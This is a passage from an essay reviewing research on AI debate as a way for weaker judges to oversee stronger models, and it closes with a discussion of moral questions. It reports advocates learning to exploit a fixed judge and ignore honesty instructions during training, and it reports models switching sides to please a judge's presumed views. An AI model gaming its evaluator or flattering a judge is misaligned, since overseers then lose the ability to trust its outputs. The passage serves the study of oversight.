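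The researchers then made the advocates more persuasive without retraining them. An advocate wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which hadn't read the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Some advocates also revised their drafts after criticism. This produced 20 advocates of varying skill from four models. The researchers rated them in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge's verdicts were more accurate when the advocates had higher ratings.

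In consultancy, where a lone advocate argues to the judge, the same improvements made the judge less accurate. They helped the advocate more when it was arguing for the wrong answer, perhaps because these models were already good at defending correct answers and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The improvements helped the judge only when advocates argued both sides, which is the best experimental support so far for the view that equal advocates cancel out.

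When the researchers read the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the most common cause was a weak case from the truthful advocate, usually because it chose poor quotations. Better advocates should make that mistake less often, so accuracy had room to keep rising.

The researchers say their results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. In the economists' coin game, the jury could also trust that every head it saw was real.

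### When the judge can see everything

Besides having read a book that the judge hasn't, a superhuman advocate may understand things that the judge couldn't follow even with all the evidence in front of her. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* therefore added questions in mathematics, programming, logic and science on which the judge had the same information as the advocates but less ability. It used nine sets of questions and four AI judges.

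Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of question. But half of the consultants were arguing for a wrong answer, so a judge might have done better by ignoring them. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is a harder test. When judges couldn't see the text, debate helped all of them except the weakest. On the other written questions, debate clearly helped only one of the four judges. Another showed no reliable difference, and the weakest and strongest did better without debate. The strongest was the same model as the advocates and could learn little from them.

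The researchers rated the skill of five advocates and compared the judge's accuracy with each. Stronger advocates led to modestly more accurate verdicts, and the effect was smaller on questions without a hidden text. The advantage of arguing for the truth grew with skill only when the text was hidden.

The results on questions without a hidden text are weak evidence that the first study's result doesn't generalize. The five advocates' ratings on these questions were close together, which means the better advocates were barely more persuasive than the worse ones, so the experiment can't show what a large increase in persuasive skill would do. The judge could also work out many of these answers without help, so it had less reason to rely on either advocate.

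### How wide can the gap get?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how ability generally relates to successful supervision. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. They also rated each model as a judge and as an advocate trying to get past the judge.

More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of debate questions. The advocates' ratings stayed roughly constant as their general ability rose. Engels and colleagues expected this, because both sides of the debate gain the extra ability. The advocates' gains cancelled out in a weak sense, in that stronger advocates neither misled the judge more often nor informed it better.

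They then estimated how well weaker models could supervise much stronger ones through a chain. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. In debate, the chain succeeds 51.7% of the time when the final system is rated 400 points above the first judge, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's replies about ten times out of eleven. As the gap widens further, the success rate settles at about 50%.

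That is the rate a judge would achieve by flipping a coin. Debate has a higher rate than the three other contests studied, where the estimates were between 9% and 14%, but only because random play almost never succeeds in those contests. The higher rate is therefore no evidence that debate would work across a gap this wide.

These percentages come from straight lines fitted to the results of existing models. A gap can widen because the advocates improve or because the judge is weaker, and the fitted lines suggest that a weak judge is the bigger problem in debate. If so, making the advocates stronger might be fairly harmless, but it wouldn't make up for a judge who can't follow the argument.

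### What the judge does with an objection

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined why debate helps some judges and not others. One advocate proposed an answer to a programming or visual logic problem and defended it. The other, the critic, was free to agree or disagree with the answer, unlike in a debate with assigned sides. The judge saw the problem and the whole answer, and decided whether the answer was correct.

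In each of the five pairs of models tested, the stronger model played both advocates and the weaker one was the judge. The gains in the table are in points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by always accepting. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Advocates and judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
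|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt. The last two differences could easily be chance.

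Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. Two of the five pairs gained nothing from debate. In both, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the advocates had said. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, we can't tell from these results which one matters more.

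Debate helped despite a wide gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic problems and its judge solved only 12.5%, yet adding a critic brought one of the largest gains. Checking an objection can be much easier than solving the problem. In the logic problems, a critic could point to a pattern that the proposed answer got wrong, and the judge could check that pattern.

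In all three successful pairs, the judge was about as accurate as the critic. That is good news if the critic aims for the correct answer. It probably did here, since the researchers had told it to argue for its own view and hadn't trained it to win. Rewarding a critic for winning shifts its aim from being correct to winning.

### Training against a judge who doesn't change

Training finds the judge's weaknesses automatically, whereas the earlier examples treated them as fixed facts that an advocate might happen to exploit. An advocate tries many arguments, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. This can lead to judge hacking even if no one intends to deceive the judge.

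Suppose a model can solve 30% of its problems, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 34% of the model's answers. Now suppose that some feature unrelated to correctness leads the judge to accept 40% of wrong answers. A model that always includes the feature gets 55% of its answers accepted, though it still solves only 30% of the problems. To reach 55% without the feature, it would have to solve 56% of them, and in training it will usually learn to use the feature before it learns to solve that many.

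An opponent should slow this down. If it points out the feature and the judge believes it, wrong answers lose their advantage and solving problems becomes the better strategy again. But training also rewards the opponent for anything that makes the judge reject an answer, even a correct one, so both sides can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. One advocate wrote a solution, and the other argued that it was wrong. A weaker model, which didn't change during training, judged whether the final answer was correct. One model played both advocates, so they improved together. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

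Without a critic, the judge gave the solutions higher and higher scores as training went on, while their accuracy rose at first and then fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solutions' accuracy didn't fall the same way. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline is more useful, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

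This success depended on limiting the length of the critic's statements. Before the researchers did so, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting a weakness in the judge. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless the rules restrain the players. Their limits of up to 150 words worked, but they leave a critic little room to explain a subtle error, which could be a serious problem on harder questions.

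Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Under one set of instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded for winning. Similarly, when the researchers told the first advocate to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

They also trained a critic to convince the judge of the truth, whether or not the solution was correct, and rewarded it using the answer key. The model could learn to recognize correct solutions well, but it was slow to learn to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or inconsistent. Either way, a truthful advocate may know which answer is right but be unable to convince the judge.

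### What an extra rebuttal did for a weaker judge

To test a wider gap between the advocates and the judge, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. They then compared three arrangements, in which the judge saw only the solution, the solution and a critique, or the solution, a critique and a rebuttal from the first advocate.

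Each extra statement helped. When the judge saw the rebuttal, it remained reliable longest and the solutions were most accurate, nearly matching those produced with the ordinary judge and a critique alone. Early tests with the ordinary judge, however, found no benefit from the rebuttal.

A rebuttal therefore made up for part of the judge's weakness, even though the advocates behaved badly. The critic often made unfounded accusations, which the weakened judge tended to believe when nobody answered them, and the rebuttals became more aggressive as training went on. Kenton and colleagues saw that the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal, although they don't fully understand why debate kept it reliable. The result modestly supports the view that equal advocates can expose each other, because rebuttals made the verdicts more accurate even though both advocates were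 trying to manipulate the judge.

In the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues studied, rebuttals had almost no effect. Where debate helped, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in at least 94% of cases. The advocates had not been trained against the judge, so rebuttals had less manipulation to correct. That may explain the different result, but the tasks and models also differed.

Other recent results are mixed. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar 2026 study by Wells and others found that solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. They think this happened partly because the model could already solve most of the problems, and so had less to gain from improving its mathematics. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Gould and others, in which adding a critic made verdicts more accurate but selecting the critic's most persuasive statements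 added little.

### Replacing the contest with a joint search

If weak judges struggle to choose between skilled opponents, perhaps the advocates should collaborate instead. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrow an idea from mediation between people. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the *crux*, the specific claim or step causing their disagreement. After each exchange, either one may adopt the other's answer. The judge sees the discussion and gives the final answer.

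They tested this on 620 difficult questions that two AI models had answered differently, one of them correctly. The judge was a much weaker model. They compared the joint search with a debate between the same two models and with a third arrangement, in which the judge read arguments that the two models had written independently.

| Set of questions | Judge alone | Debate | Separate arguments | Joint search | Always choosing the better model's answer |
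|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24% | 57% | 56% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 17% | 52% | 59% | 66% | 69% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (the hardest set) | 17% | 38% | 55% | 49% | 62% |

Across two pairs of advisers and two judges, the judges were right on average 62.1% of the time after a joint search, 57.0% after separate arguments and 49.2% after a debate.

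On the hardest questions, the judge's accuracy after debates was well below the 50% expected from picking one of the two models' answers at random. The judge may sometimes have chosen a third answer. But accuracy on those questions was 55% when the same models argued separately, so the exchange between opponents seems to have lowered it.

Much of the gain from joint search seems to have come from the weaker model giving way to the stronger one. One model in each pair was right much more often than the other, and always choosing its answer would have given 64.6% accuracy overall, although a judge wouldn't know in advance which model that was. Because the advocates weren't equally skilled, the debates in this study are a poor test of whether equal advocates cancel out.

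The judge had almost no influence on the outcome. The two models ended up agreeing on all but about a dozen questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer more than 99% of the time. More than a third of those shared answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call these cases agreement traps and warn that people could come to rely on a false consensus.

They assume the advisers are broadly honest and say both methods are vulnerable otherwise. But debate at least rewards an advocate for exposing a dishonest opponent, while two dishonest advisers in a joint search could agree on a falsehood. Joint search seems better suited to combining the knowledge of systems we already trust than to finding out whether we should trust them.

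Joint search also lost its advantage over debate as the judge improved. With one pair of advisers, it beat debate by about six points for the weakest judges, but debate was about three points ahead for stronger ones. Stronger judges could apparently learn something from the advisers' disagreement.

### How far the trend reaches

The advocates in these experiments were far from superhuman persuaders. In the DeepMind study, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems unaided, and the advocates' solutions peaked at 75%. When Kenton and colleagues tested later versions of each advocate against earlier versions of its opponent, neither advocate clearly improved after about 40% of training. The studies by Elasky and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues had the largest gaps in ability, but neither trained its advocates to win. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems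 that out-persuaded champion debaters argued alone. Only one debate study in this section, the one with the hidden stories, used human judges, and its advocates were 2023 models.

Accuracy may not keep rising beyond this range. In the simple model, if the effect of the merits grows with the square root of the advocates' shared skill *s*, a judge's bias toward the worse side eventually outweighs it, but verdicts can improve for a long time first. For example, the log-odds of a correct verdict could be √*s* − 0.1*s*, where 0.1*s* is the worse side's advantage in manipulation.

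| Skill of both advocates | 1 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 100 | 121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better side wins | 71% | 83% | 89% | 92% | 89% | 50% | 25% |

A researcher who tested skills from 1 to 25 would find that stronger advocates always produced better verdicts, but that trend would be a poor guide to what happens at 100. Under different assumptions, accuracy would keep rising or level off, and the experiments so far don't show which curve is correct.

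We also might not notice when we had passed the peak. In the DeepMind comparison without a critic, the judge became more satisfied as the answers got worse.

People may also fail to notice when an adviser is consistently wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they never learned the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, which were not reliably different. The study didn't test debate, but a human judge would face the same problem. She could learn which of the advocates' methods mislead her only on questions where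 somebody can tell her the answer, and she needs debate least on those questions.

When evidence is checkable and both advocates improve together, making them somewhat more persuasive has usually helped the judge or done no harm. This trend justifies some confidence about modest increases in skill, and it counts against the fear that debate must fail as soon as the advocates surpass the judge. It supports using debate now on questions with checkable evidence, while testing whether the benefit lasts.

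Weakening the judge is one way to study a wider gap between judge and advocates without waiting for stronger advocates. In the DeepMind study, a weaker judge made debate much less robust, and the extra rebuttal restored only part of the loss. The next step would be to weaken the judge in stages until even the rebuttal stops helping. This would show where verdicts peak for that judge, although a weakened AI model may not fail in the same way as a person judging advocates far cleverer than she is.

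## On moral questions, is the judge's leaning a bias or a value?

A judge who still doubts after a debate that anyone ever built a supersonic airliner has made a mistake that anyone can look up. But our judge of the sacrifice starts at 30 out of 100 and is still at 30 after hearing both advocates. She may have applied her values to the question, which seems to be the purpose of a debate about values, or she may have kept a prejudice that neither advocate could shift.

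Calling the judge's leaning a bias or a value assumes an answer to the question the advocates are debating. If being alive now gives people a stronger claim, her preference for the living reflects the merits; otherwise it is a bias.

Her leaning may also have several causes. Suppose she believes that members of a society owe each other things they don't owe to strangers, and she can picture her neighbors losing money but not anyone in the year 2500. Her leaning is −0.85 on the simple model's log-odds scale. Say that −0.20 comes from her belief about society and −0.65 from the limits of her imagination. If the merits favor the sacrifice by 0.5 and the manipulation is balanced, she rules for the sacrifice 41% of the time. Without the part from her imagination, she would rule for it 57% of the time. The more likely verdict therefore depends on whether we count that part among her values.

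### When she ends where she began

Someone who thinks the debate succeeded can point out that a single superhuman adviser might have moved the judge to 80 or to 5, while two equal ones left her with a view that is still recognizably hers. On this account, the judge of a moral question is one of the people whose values the decision ought to respect, not an instrument for detecting some fact outside herself. Sniderman and Theriault's experiments with opposing political frames fit this account.

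But 30 is a verdict, which she reached by combining her values with her factual beliefs and whatever she happened to picture. If she holds that suffering counts the same whenever it happens, for example, returning to 30 could take her away from her values. A slave owner in 1800 who heard the best possible case for abolition might also have ended where he started, and hardly anyone would now call that debate a success.

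The slave owner example is also the best argument for the opposite view, that ending at 30 is a failure. People have felt certain about moral matters and been badly wrong, and our judge heard both sides to test convictions like these, including her own first reaction.

Some philosophers also distrust leanings because of their origin. An *evolutionary debunking argument* holds that natural selection gave us many of our moral reactions because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true, and that learning this should lower our confidence in them. Indifference to people five centuries from now is an obvious target, since caring about them would not have helped anyone leave more children. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider how such arguments bear on the main technical approaches to aligning AI with human values.

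But natural selection also helps explain why parents love their children and why pain seems bad. A judge who threw out every reaction it helps explain would have no basis for weighing the advocates' reasons. Dale and Saad favor a "parliamentary" approach to alignment, which draws on several moral views instead of relying on one. A view that counts future people equally would then keep some influence even if our judge rejected it.

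Calling her return a failure also assumes that she never examined her leaning, and we can't tell that from her final number. A judge who followed every argument and found the case for the sacrifice too weak would also finish at 30. If we treated movement as the sign of real reflection, we would reward whichever advocate moved her, by whatever means.

A compromise is to let the judge decide whether her leaning is a bias or a value once she knows where it came from. Any part she disowns, as with the names in the story about the family, is a bias by her own standards. But if she learns that her sense of what neighbors owe each other comes from growing up in a village where people rebuilt each other's barns, and she is glad to have learned loyalty there, that part is a value. This view can count one part of a leaning as a bias and another as a value, and nobody has to know the moral truth to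 apply it.

Its weakness is that her endorsement is another verdict the same two advocates can try to sway. One will call her loyalty a relic of village life, the other will call it wisdom that city people have lost, and both descriptions could be accurate. Some ugly leanings also survive when people learn where they came from. A vindictive man may learn that he wants revenge because his father beat him and still want it just as much. AI safety researcher Wei Dai points out another obstacle in a forum comment, arguing that morality is largely a status game and that people lose status by admitting it. A judge who opposes the sacrifice because her friends would think her a fanatic for supporting it is unlikely to say so.

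Endorsement seems most useful if the judge sets her standards before hearing either advocate. She might write down that names and photographs shouldn't count, but that ties between living people may. The advocates would then find it harder to talk her into disowning standards that hurt their case. The list can't be binding, though, because she may hear something in the debate that ought to change it.

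### An AI judge that rarely changed sides

The 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues on moral dilemmas and disputed opinions show how consistent a judge can be on such questions. The same AI judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, ruled on each of 145 questions many times, with different advocates. The table compares how often it chose its usual side with what coin flips would produce, since even random verdicts seldom split exactly in half.

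| Format | Verdicts per question | Verdicts for the judge's usual side | Expected from a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, taking turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, writing simultaneously | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The lone advocates argued for both sides of each question, so a judge that believed whoever was speaking would have split its verdicts evenly. The judge mostly didn't split them evenly, and its verdicts were more consistent with two advocates. Something other than the advocates' identity and style decided most of these verdicts.

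Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs are responsible, but they didn't measure them and recommend that future studies do so. A large share of the original questions also came from a collection that deliberately includes easy cases, in which one action is much more clearly right. A good judge would give the same verdict on those every time. Even if the researchers had asked the judge for its opinion beforehand and found that it always returned to that opinion, they had no answer key to show that the opinion was wrong, so they couldn't have told a wise judge from a stubborn one.

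Carro and colleagues also let one model choose its side before each turn-taking debate. The model first read a description of a judge whose outlook clashed with its own view. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution read about a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would favor, but rarely switched when they received no description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would argue alone, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would face an opponent.

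The judge who gave the verdicts never saw these descriptions and was instructed to stay objective. The switching therefore shows what the advocates expected a certain kind of person to reward. It doesn't show that such a person would have ruled that way, or that the ruling would have been wrong. We also can't assume that the model's original view was correct. But the switching does support the worry that advocates who are allowed to choose their sides will defend what the judge already believes. If they do, our judge might never hear anyone defend the sacrifice.

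Another of their results makes the verdicts harder to interpret. The advocates won more often when defending their own views, but a different model, GPT-5-chat, tended to rate arguments against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. It compared single arguments without being told who had written them. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold takes more elaborate argument, which may look like quality. The judge's leaning may also explain the difference. If the judge shared the advocates' opinions, which is quite possible for models trained on similar text, it would have favored those opinions even when the arguments for them were less polished.

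The advocates had stable moral leanings too. When obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, they consistently put the law first. This could be a considered ranking or a habit picked up in training, and asking the question in more ways wouldn't show which.

### Dai's exchange with the debate researchers

UK AISI wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system trained by debate would be safe enough to use for research on AI. It avoided most of this difficulty by excluding questions that involve value judgments, and it expects moral and emotional bias to matter less in AI research. It argues that judges' random errors should average out over training, and that only systematic errors are a worry. It proposes checking judges for known biases, but accepts that they may also have unknown ones.

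In the comments on the online version, Dai asked what would happen when debate takes judges far from familiar cases. A person who faces an unfamiliar kind of question may give a confused answer, or may need a lot of time and philosophical reasoning to give a good one. An advocate could also cause the confusion on purpose, much as users "jailbreak" a chatbot with strange inputs. Dai sees philosophy as the general way people handle unfamiliar questions, but says it is slow and may be hard for machines to learn.

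Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, broadly agreed. He hoped for rules that would end a debate with a report of uncertainty when its questions had drifted too far from those people usually get right. He also suggested replacing some of the human judgments with formal specifications, such as code and proofs. Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that a formal account of a philosophical matter is correct. His examples included decision theory, the study of rational choice, where solutions that looked good at first turned out to have flaws.

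Dai also worried that where human philosophy ends up depends on the path it takes, because people who accept a wrong idea are hard to talk out of it. He cited the split between the analytic and continental traditions as an apparent example. He hoped that people make progress over time if nobody interferes, but he thought the process was fragile and probably couldn't withstand much outside pressure.

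Irving replied with an analogy to Newton's physics, which is wrong in extreme conditions but still useful within the range where people have tested it. He thinks it may be easier for debate to show that a question lies outside a theory's tested range than to discover the better theory. The AI systems might then know answers that people couldn't use. He accepted that this is tolerable only if lacking perfect solutions doesn't harm people, as it could in a contest between rival AI systems.

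If the judge applied this approach to the sacrifice, she would learn that her moral sense is unreliable about people five centuries away, and she would reach no verdict. That might be the honest outcome, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish that her moral sense is unreliable there. Physicists found the limits of Newton's theory partly by measuring the orbit of Mercury, and nobody can measure a moral error in that way. Philosophers can look for cases in which a moral view has consequences that almost nobody accepts, but deciding whether to reject the view or accept the consequences again takes judgment.

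Another commenter strongly disagreed with Dai about where the difficulty lies. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, and the commenter expected these to cause trouble in technical subjects sooner than in philosophy. The commenter thought ethical questions have no true answer, so people have to weigh their intuitions against each other to discover what they want. The commenter agreed that humanity could choose the wrong kind of moral deliberation and waste most of the future's value, but this problem seemed "totally orthogonal" to making debate work in UK AISI's technical sense.

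That reply seems right about the safety case, because a debate over how to store data for an AI agent doesn't require a theory of moral deliberation. But it offers little to someone who wants two superhuman advocates to argue about the sacrifice. For her, the debate is the process of moral deliberation, so she faces the problem the commenter sets aside. Many philosophers also reject the claim that ethics has no true answers.

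Even if the claim is correct, Dai's worry about paths remains. If the judge would favor the sacrifice after one sequence of good arguments and oppose it after another, there would be no single answer to what she wants on reflection, and whoever chose the sequence would determine her view.

Dai sets a very high standard for a solution. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that protecting people from AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. He thinks it likely that this or one of several comparable problems can't be solved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades. In his forum comment, he calls for an account of how to deliberate about values that is convincing enough for everyone to end up agreeing with it. People ended legal slavery without such an account, but it took them a very long time, and they didn't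 face superhuman advocates.

### What the judge is told to reward

Researchers have also objected to the obvious instruction for the judge, which is to rule for the side she believes is right after hearing both. An advocate whose excellent arguments raise her confidence in his side from 30 to 45 percent still loses, as does one who doesn't move her at all, so training doesn't reward the better arguments. Under this instruction, she also shouldn't rule for the sacrifice merely because she caught its opponent in a lie. Basing verdicts on her beliefs may therefore be a poor way to train advocates to argue honestly.

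A stricter instruction tells the judge to rule against the first advocate who says something she can recognize as false. One of the people who wrote UK AISI's safety case hopes for a similar effect from debates that break an argument into parts, because an advocate can then lose on a single inconsistency instead of burying it among many claims. That person was replying to a commenter who expected superhuman advocates to settle into a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge," and was unsure whether honesty would win. On the sacrifice, an advocate would lose under this rule for a false claim about a fund that collapsed, but much of each side's case consists of moral claims that nobody can show to be false in the same way.

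The judge could instead reward whoever argued better. She might then rule for the sacrifice while still thinking it wrong, as school debate judges often rule for a side they disagree with, and her verdict would no longer be evidence about her values. The instruction to "stay objective," which Carro and colleagues gave their AI judge, is similarly ambiguous. On a moral question, it could mean setting one's values aside or applying them evenly. The organizers have to decide whether they want the judge's own view or her assessment of the advocates before they can say whether her leaning biased the verdict.

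### Checks that need no answer key

Organizers can learn something about a verdict without knowing the right one. They can check whether:

1. the verdict stays the same when the advocates speak in the other order;
2. similar judges reach it too;
3. the judge still holds it some months later;
4. she keeps it after learning which appeals moved her.

Failing any of the first three is informative even on a moral question. If the judge opposes the sacrifice when one advocate speaks last and supports it when the other does, neither verdict reflects a settled value. Organizers could also test Dai's worry about paths by giving similar judges the same arguments in different orders over several weeks.

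Passing them is much weaker evidence, because repetition removes noise but not a shared bias. Debate doesn't remove a shared bias either, as Irving explains in a comment. Debate is meant to imitate, with less work, a hypothetical full process that follows every line of argument. If people are systematically biased, the full process may already give unsafe answers, however well debate imitates it. His example is that people in his own field love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

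Suppose that every available judge finds it hard to picture people in 2500. On the log-odds scale, this is worth 3 against the sacrifice, while the merits are worth 0.5 in its favor. Suppose also that speaking last is worth 0.3, that the judges have no other leaning, and that all other manipulation balances. The invented results would be:

| Hearing | Judges who rule against the sacrifice |
|---|---|
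| Its advocate speaks last | 90% |
| Its opponent speaks last | 94% |
| Six months later, averaged over both orders | 92% |
| Advocates must describe a living family and a family in 2500 in equal detail | 38% |

The verdict may not reflect a firm moral conviction, even though it is almost the same in either order and after six months, and any two judges would agree about 86% of the time. The majority changes sides in the last row, which assumes that equal detail removes the difficulty completely.

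The organizers can now show the judges the last two rows and ask whether the amount of detail should matter. A judge may reply that detail is irrelevant and that she simply cares more about the living. But then she would still have favored the living when the detail was equal. If she changed sides in the last hearing, she has reason to doubt her explanation. A judge who opposed the sacrifice in every hearing has a good claim to be expressing a value.

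This evidence comes from an experiment, so the judge doesn't have to take either advocate's word about how the other manipulated her. Letting her rehear the case without the appeal is also better than asking her to discount it, because in the detective debates, readers who already knew a trick were just as likely to choose the side that used it. With human judges, the organizers would again need different people for the second hearing, so they would learn more about the group than about any one member.

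Someone has to guess which appeal to remove, and a superhuman advocate may rely on one that no organizer would think of. Equally skilled advocates can help by nominating the appeals they suspect in each other's cases. The organizers should test nominations from both sides, because testing only the appeals against the sacrifice would push the judges toward favoring it.

The last check still misses a leaning that the judges share and are content with. Everyone who could judge the sacrifice is alive now and would have to make it. Even a panel drawn from every country and profession would include no one from 2500.
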